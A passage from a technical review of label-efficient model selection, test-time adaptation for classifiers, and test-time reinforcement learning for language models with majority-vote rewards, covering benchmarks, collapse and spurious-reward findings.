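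CODA had the lowest total loss over the first 100 labels on 18 of the 26 tasks. The table shows the accuracy gap between the chosen model and the best one, in points, averaged over those 100 steps. Uncertainty sampling selects for labelling the inputs on which the candidates' average prediction is most spread out.

| Task | Random labels | Uncertainty sampling | ModelSelector | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
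| Paintings to photographs | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.02 |
| Sketches to clip art | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Wildlife cameras | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 22.3 |

On Camelyon17, the task most like the hospital's, labelling randomly chosen examples worked better than CODA. The consensus was a poor starting point there, so with no labels CODA's choice was 11.3 points below the best model. After 50 labels it was 0.6 points below, about the same as with random examples.

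The CoLA result is more worrying because extra labels made CODA's choice worse. The model it chose was 0.4 points below the best after 50 labels and 56 points below after 100. CODA had switched to a model that gives every sentence the same label, having estimated that the classes were more balanced than they were. Class imbalance also hurt CODA on CivilComments, though not on the wildlife photographs. A hospital where few patients have pneumonia should check CODA's choice against a plain count of mistakes on randomly chosen images.

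Random sampling also compared better with other methods in a later test than in the original benchmark. For *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) collected 16,977 trained candidates for six image datasets with few labels, most of them from programs written by AI agents. Given at most 25 labels, random sampling was among the best methods on average. CODA and ModelSelector often found the best candidate sooner, but on one set of eye scans both found it with fewer than 25 labels and then, after 40 labels, switched to one about 30 points worse. Random sampling's results varied a lot between runs, which is a drawback for a hospital because it gets only one run. The test involved a shortage of labels rather than a distribution shift, so it is more relevant to the selection methods than to the hospital's problem.

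### Labels for a model that keeps adapting

In test-time adaptation, a label can help train the model or choose its settings. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses each label for both. Its method, HILTTA, first predicts on a batch, then makes seven copies of the model and adapts each with a different value of one hyperparameter, such as the learning rate. A person labels about 3% of the images, which HILTTA selects because their predictions are uncertain and they differ from one another. HILTTA keeps the copy with the best validation score, trains it on the labelled images, and uses it to start the next batch.

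The validation score can't just be the loss on the new labels, since a batch supplies only a handful. HILTTA adds a second term, the distance between a copy's predictions and those of the unadapted model. It scales both terms to run from 0 to 1 across the copies, and averages over time:

$$\bar L_t=0.5\,\bar L_{t-1}+0.5\,(S_{\text{loss}}+S_{\text{distance}}).$$

The table shows error rates in percent on a continuous stream of ImageNet-C corruptions. The first three columns use no labels and one fixed setting.

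| Method | Worst setting | Average setting | Best setting | With HILTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 95.2 | 73.1 | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| SHOT | 99.2 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 60.7 |
| EATA | 62.4 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.1 |
| SAR | 90.6 | 70.7 | 62.2 | 58.9 |

For Tent, choosing the copy only by its loss on the labels gave an error of 90.5%, far worse than the average setting. Zhao and colleagues had warned about this greedy choice, which was made here with even less evidence. Adding the distance term cut the error to 66.0%, averaging over time cut it to 62.6%, and training on the labels cut it to 58.4%. The labels therefore helped only when combined with a rule that kept the model near its starting point.

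Fewer labels may be enough. On CIFAR-10-C, labelling 0.3% of the images, by asking for labels only on every tenth batch, gave an error of 17.1% in one of the paper's tables and 18.6% in another. Tent, which uses no labels, had an average error of 27.8%, and 18.1% with its best setting.

Later methods have mostly tried to use fewer labels for training. Wang and Ding (2025), in *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced EATTA, which asks for one label per batch, for the image whose prediction changes most when the program adds slight noise to its features. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, also choose which batches to label, favouring those with many confident predictions. Within such a batch they label the image whose prediction has moved furthest from that of a slowly changing copy of the model. They report these errors on ImageNet-C:

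| Method | Labels per batch of 64 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0 | 56.9% |
| HILTTA | 3 | 53.7% |
| EATTA | 1 | 54.6% |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3% |

Wang and Ding themselves report 53.8% for EATTA, so differences of under a point between these methods mean little. The first few labels matter most. On ImageNet-K, a set of sketches, going from no labels to one label every five batches lowered a vision transformer's error from 66.8% to 59.1%.

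PORTAL, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses labels to decide whether to adapt. It compares the unchanged model with several adapted versions, and stops collecting labels once no other version can overtake the leading one within the remaining budget. On PACS, with images arriving class by class, the adapted version that had done well in other orders was 22.6% accurate, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model and 51.3% for PORTAL. On CIFAR-10-C, PORTAL reached 79.3% with 612 labels, about the same as a rule that used 7,065. But always using one adapted version gave 79.7% with no labels, so the labels didn't improve accuracy here, though they could have helped if that version had failed.

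### Training or validation

HILTTA's results suggest that training on labels doesn't make up for a badly chosen hyperparameter. When Tent was given the same training on labelled images, its error on ImageNet-C was 95.0% with the worst fixed learning rate and 58.5% with the best.

Lin and colleagues compared two ways of using the target labels. In the first, they trained on all the labels and chose a candidate model by label-free scores. In the second, they trained on half the labels and used the other half to choose. The table shows how many points of accuracy the second plan gained or lost relative to the first.

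| Dataset | Random labels for choosing | CODA for choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | −4.7 | −2.5 |
| Scenes | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Satellite images | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| Eye scans | +26.1 | +21.2 |
| Counting objects | −5.8 | −29.1 |
| Driving scenes | +10.0 | +14.6 |

Validating on randomly sampled labels lowers performance by up to six points where the label-free scores were already good, and raises it by 10 to 26 points where they failed. Nobody can tell beforehand which case applies, which is a good reason to reserve some labels for validation. Six datasets are too few to say how many, however, and CODA's loss on the counting task shows that validation can fail to protect against a poor choice.

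The same labels can sometimes be used both to choose between models and to train them. PORTAL records every candidate's predictions before it receives a label, uses the label to compare the candidates, and only then trains on it to improve predictions on later batches. Training on the labels raised its accuracy on PACS from 59.7% to 72.6%. Training before comparing would favour whichever candidate had memorised the labelled images.

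### Reusing one small sample

A hundred labels can be enough to compare two classifiers but may mislead a hospital choosing among 200. If all 200 were 80% accurate and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 90% on 100 random X-rays, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that it had met its 88% requirement. Real classifiers make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this overestimate but doesn't eliminate it.

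Repeated search makes this worse because each round builds on the highest-scoring candidates from the last. Lin and colleagues had agents write programs, score them on a small validation set and improve the highest scorers. On one of the eye-scan tasks, the program chosen by validation score did 47 points worse than the best program found, while on several other tasks the gap was less than one point. Reuse of the validation set is probably not the only cause of the large gap, since the labelled examples had equal numbers from each class and eye scans in general do not.

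If the hospital uses 60 of its labels to choose a model and keeps 40 random ones as a test set, the standard error of an accuracy near 88% is about 5 points, which is too large to settle a close case. Small samples are better for ruling out very poor options, as when Cygert and colleagues used 100 labels to avoid settings that made the model collapse.

### Late, costly and missing labels

Late labels are a serious problem for a model that keeps adapting, because by the time they arrive the model has changed. Huzaifa and colleagues found that methods that train on such labels get sharply worse as the delay grows. With fixed models like A and B, delay only postpones the choice between them, because the hospital can store both classifiers' predictions and compare them when the diagnoses come in.

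The first labels to arrive may not be representative, however. Confirmed diagnoses might come first for patients who had a CT scan, who tend to be sicker. Zhang and colleagues show that if this shifts the measured lead by a bias $b$, the chance of choosing the worse candidate is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt m\,(\Delta+b)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score for one image. When $b$ is large enough to reverse the sign of the lead, more labels make the wrong choice more likely. If A truly leads by 2.4 points and the bias is 4 points in B's favour, the hospital picks B 64% of the time with 100 labels and 87% of the time with 1,000.

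How much work labelling takes depends on what the expert has to do. Li and colleagues assume 3 to 5 seconds per image, which may be realistic for photographs of dogs but not for X-rays. In *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (2025), the expert says only whether the model's answer is right. This is as informative as a full label when there are two classes, but with more classes, learning that one model's answer is wrong doesn't show whether another model's different answer is right. Niu and colleagues also describe methods that learn from doctors' corrections to a model's output on medical images. Doctors could make these corrections as part of their ordinary work.

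The images on which A and B disagree are probably hard for radiologists too. If the radiologist mislabels 10% of them, without favouring either classifier, the measured lead shrinks by a fifth, and the hospital needs about 56% more labels for the same confidence. A second reader would reduce these errors but double the cost of labelling.

Some labels never become available. If a doctor treats a patient early because a model warned of sepsis, and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the warning was right.

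## Language models that train on unlabelled test questions

The same problem arises when people use a language model on questions without an answer key. They can continue training the model on the questions it has to answer. In the best-known method, test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times, and training rewards each answer that matches the most common one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues compared four methods on five models and six benchmarks in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). They fixed the amount of training for each benchmark and measured accuracy at the end, instead of using the true answers to pick the best checkpoint. The table counts the 30 model-benchmark pairs.

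| What earns a reward | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy (RENT) | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Matching the majority (TTRL) | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Matching the majority across rephrased questions (Co-Reward) | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Matching the majority, with smaller updates after close votes (their own method) | 27 | 1 | 2 |

TTRL raised accuracy in 18 of 20 pairs on maths problems with open answers, but in only 5 of 10 on multiple-choice questions. Some losses were severe, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B's fall from 39.5% to 10.9% on maths questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. All five models date from 2024 and have at most 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

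### Objectives that need no answers

*Test-time learning* trains the model to predict the questions themselves. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) lowers the perplexity of each question $x$ with $T$ tokens,

$$\mathcal P(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The method trains only a small set of added parameters. It assumes that getting better at predicting the questions will also make the model better at predicting the right answers, because the same parameters do both and because the perplexities of questions and answers moved together in the paper's experiments.

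The questions come from outside the model, so training it to predict them doesn't reinforce its own mistakes. This training is most likely to help when the target differs in vocabulary or style. But a model can learn how radiologists phrase their questions without getting better at diagnosis. Without labelled answers, a hospital could use held-out questions to check that perplexity is falling, but not that the model's answers are improving.

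*Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier method, which retrieves texts similar to the input and trains the model on them. On computer code, this cut the bits needed to encode each byte of text by more than 60%, but that figure too measures how well the model predicts text, not how often it answers correctly.

Entropy minimisation works much as it does for classifiers, except that RENT averages the entropy over all the tokens of a response. A model can therefore fail in a new way, by repeating itself, which lowers the average because repeated text is easy to predict. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) observed this repetition with two entropy rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. When they rewarded the probability of the whole response instead, the responses became too short, because every extra token lowers the product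 of the token probabilities.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced TTRL, which compares only the final answers of responses and ignores their wording. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. The model then trains on 32 of the responses, with a reward of 1 for each response whose answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 for the rest.

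### Six votes out of ten

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gives "12" six times, "15" three times and "9" once. The six responses with "12" get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the mean reward (0.6) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.49). Each "12" therefore gets a weight of +0.82 and every other response gets −1.22, so the update makes "12" more likely.

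He and colleagues give a formula for how far this could go. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model, training to the optimum on this reward would give

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

A single update goes only part of the way. Suppose each one doubles the odds of the majority answer.

| | Before | After 1 update | After 2 | After 5 |
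|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "12" | 60% | 75% | 86% | 98% |
| Accuracy if "12" is right | 60% | 75% | 86% | 98% |
| Accuracy if "15" is right | 30% | 19% | 11% | 2% |

The calculation does not use the true answer, so the rewards and updates are the same whether the model is becoming more accurate or less. Agreement rises to 98% in both cases.

Taking more samples does not correct a majority vote when the model favours a wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. The vote is then wrong about 75% of the time with 11 samples and 95% of the time with 65. Wang and colleagues distinguish this error from small-sample noise, which shrinks with more votes, and note that a wrong but decisive majority can look very reliable.

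Noise can still decide the outcome when two answers start close together. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of 1,792 decided questions later changed its leading answer. Before training, they could forecast which answer would win from the model's starting probabilities and from how an update to one answer affects the others. The forecast doesn't show whether the winning answer is right.

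### Reported gains

Zuo and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions, without using the correct answers for rewards. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after training. AIME and AMC are maths competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
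| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

They fixed the number of passes by dataset (80 for AIME, 30 for AMC and 10 for MATH-500), which a user without answers could also do. It is less clear whether such a user could have chosen the other settings. They report failed runs on AIME 2024 with a different sampling temperature or batch size, so trial and error on a test benchmark probably influenced the final choice. However, the entropy stayed high throughout those runs, which a user could notice without any answers.

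Part of the gain comes from better presentation. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the original ones were probably cut off.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions with three models on two benchmarks. The models reliably solved 44.5% of the questions both before and after training. Accuracy fell on another 21.6% that started out solvable, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. With Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of the questions, yet average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If accuracy on every degraded question had fallen to zero, the average could not have exceeded 46.2%,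 so either many of them lost only part of their accuracy or the 52.1% comes from an earlier checkpoint.

TTRL therefore mostly makes a model give its favoured answers more consistently. Taking a majority vote without any training has a similar effect, so it is the natural baseline. Zuo and colleagues report that single answers after training beat the original model's majority vote, by more than 20 points in one case. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) independently developed nearly the same method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, but found only limited gains when they compared majority votes before and after training. Differences in prompts may explain some of this discrepancy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that omitting the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can substantially change the starting accuracy of Qwen's maths models.

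### How wrong votes can still help

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the first pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. They attribute the difference to "lucky hits", in which a wrong pseudo-label still produces a correct reward. Suppose ten responses contain nine different wrong answers, one of them twice. The pseudo-label is wrong, but eight responses correctly get a reward of 0. But in the example with six votes for "12", only one of the ten rewards is right if the true answer is "15".

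Lucky hits limit the damage, but the wrong answer is still rewarded. They also depend on wrong answers being scattered, which is less likely when a question has only a few options. That may be why majority rewards did worse on multiple-choice questions.

Wilson (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explains how the model can improve on other questions. All questions share the same parameters. If wrong votes push those parameters in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel in a large batch, while the effects of right votes add up. Across five models, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement error. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels didn't change the update's direction, but flipping the same share by a shared rule destroyed that direction. A bias that misleads the model on many questions at once, as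 the metal token did with X-rays, would act like a shared rule. Even without such a bias, training with true answers produced better final results.

### Collapse after longer training

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 maths problems, using majority rewards. Accuracy on three held-out competitions roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. By the end, the model was writing nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because all the responses agree.

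To stop training when accuracy peaked, they measured accuracy on 1% of the problems, about 174, using the true answers. The peak came at nearly the same step on every held-out competition, so the labelled problems don't have to come from the target itself, but the method still requires some labels.

He and colleagues, who include several of TTRL's developers, accept that collapse is a general problem. They tuned four hyperparameters for five kinds of reward, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable lasted about 1,000 steps. They reply that test sets are usually small. Over 600 steps, training always collapsed with 512 or more problems but never with 32 or 128. Accuracy on other competitions improved even when they trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong.

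Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model trained on few questions soon settles on one answer to each. All its responses to a question then earn the same reward, so training stops changing the model.

TTRL can still collapse on a small test set. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it collapsed with two of the five models on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. Both models had been right less than 1% of the time at the start. The size experiments by He and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

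### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on what gains from such training show. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on true answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that even rewarding incorrect answers improved Qwen's maths models. Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

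Shao and colleagues' explanation is clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model. Clipping can favour what the model already tends to do, and Qwen's maths models tend to solve problems by writing code, which works well. Another explanation is that the test questions were in the models' training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the wording of 54.6%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts and models.

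A model can evidently have abilities that almost any training brings out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train checkpoints from different stages of a model's original training. Early checkpoints hardly improved even with true rewards, but some from the middle of training reached high accuracy with random rewards.

In response to Shao and colleagues, the TTRL group tested more model families. On MATH-500, majority rewards raised Llama 3.2 3B from 43.9% to 61.6% and Mistral-Nemo from 40.8% to 51.0%, although Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues' fixed-length runs raised Qwen2.5-7B, released in 2024, from 6.1% to 17.4% on AIME 2025. That is only three or four more questions out of 30, but it is better evidence than the MATH-500 results because the questions are newer than the model. Majority votes therefore seem to carry useful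 information, though gains for Qwen models on older benchmarks probably overstate how much.

### When to stop without answers

In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), training with one reward that needs no answers beat training with true answers on two Qwen3 models. But the researchers stopped each run at its peak validation accuracy, which can't be measured without labels. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed immediately under every such reward tested. The table shows to what extent a user without answers could have reproduced each choice of checkpoint.

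| Experiment | Stopping point | Possible without answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 30 pairs | Fixed amount of training | Yes |
| Zuo and colleagues, main results | Fixed number of passes | Yes, but other settings probably came from trials on a test benchmark |
| He and colleagues, small sets | 600 steps | Yes, but they had tuned settings in runs that tracked true accuracy |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | Peak accuracy on 174 labelled problems | No |
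| *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* | Peak validation accuracy | No |

Shafayat and colleagues also tried two remedies that need no labels. The first kept the original model's majority votes fixed throughout training, which made training much more stable at a similar accuracy. The second trained only on the one-third of problems with the largest majorities, which delayed collapse for at least three passes through that subset. They found that the reward and the distance from the original model both jump when accuracy collapses. A user could stop training at that jump, but the model would already have lost some accuracy.

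Lin and colleagues look for an earlier warning in the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. With Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, right answers made up 41.1% of the samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it fell. Their method gives less weight to unstable votes, adds small rewards for common minority answers, and makes fewer updates on questions that were once contested but now have a large majority. Average accuracy was 5.1 points higher than with TTRL for Llama 3.2 3B, 3.2 points higher for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.1 points higher for Qwen3-4B. The flip rate falls as the model settles on its answers, whether they are right or wrong.

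A bonus for rare answers can keep the model from settling on any one answer. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate that, for groups of $G$ responses, the bonus needs a coefficient above $1/\log(G-1)$ if the program adds it before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and two to three times as much if it adds it afterwards. On MATH-500, the bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 responses was right, but it lowered the accuracy of a single response. It therefore helps only users who can pick out the right response, for instance by checking it with a program. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check responses in this way and stop a popular wrong answer from winning the vote.

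### Choosing between language models

A user may also need to choose between finished language models. Agreement between models can help estimate accuracy after fine-tuning, but it was unreliable for models used without fine-tuning. A common alternative is to have other language models judge the responses. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines several judges and estimates each one's reliability without reference answers. It warns that the judges may still share biases even when agreement improves.

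*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) ranked 32 models and found that judges agreed less about those with higher quality scores (a correlation of −0.51). Choosing models by how much judges agree would therefore tend to favour weaker ones.

He et al. propose choosing which model to train further by how long it can undergo majority-vote training before collapsing. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from later training with true answers. They describe the test as label-free, but they define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, and measuring reward accuracy requires the true answers. The test does save computing, as it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

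A user who can get answers to a few of the test questions can use a more direct method, active model selection, which *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) applies to language models.
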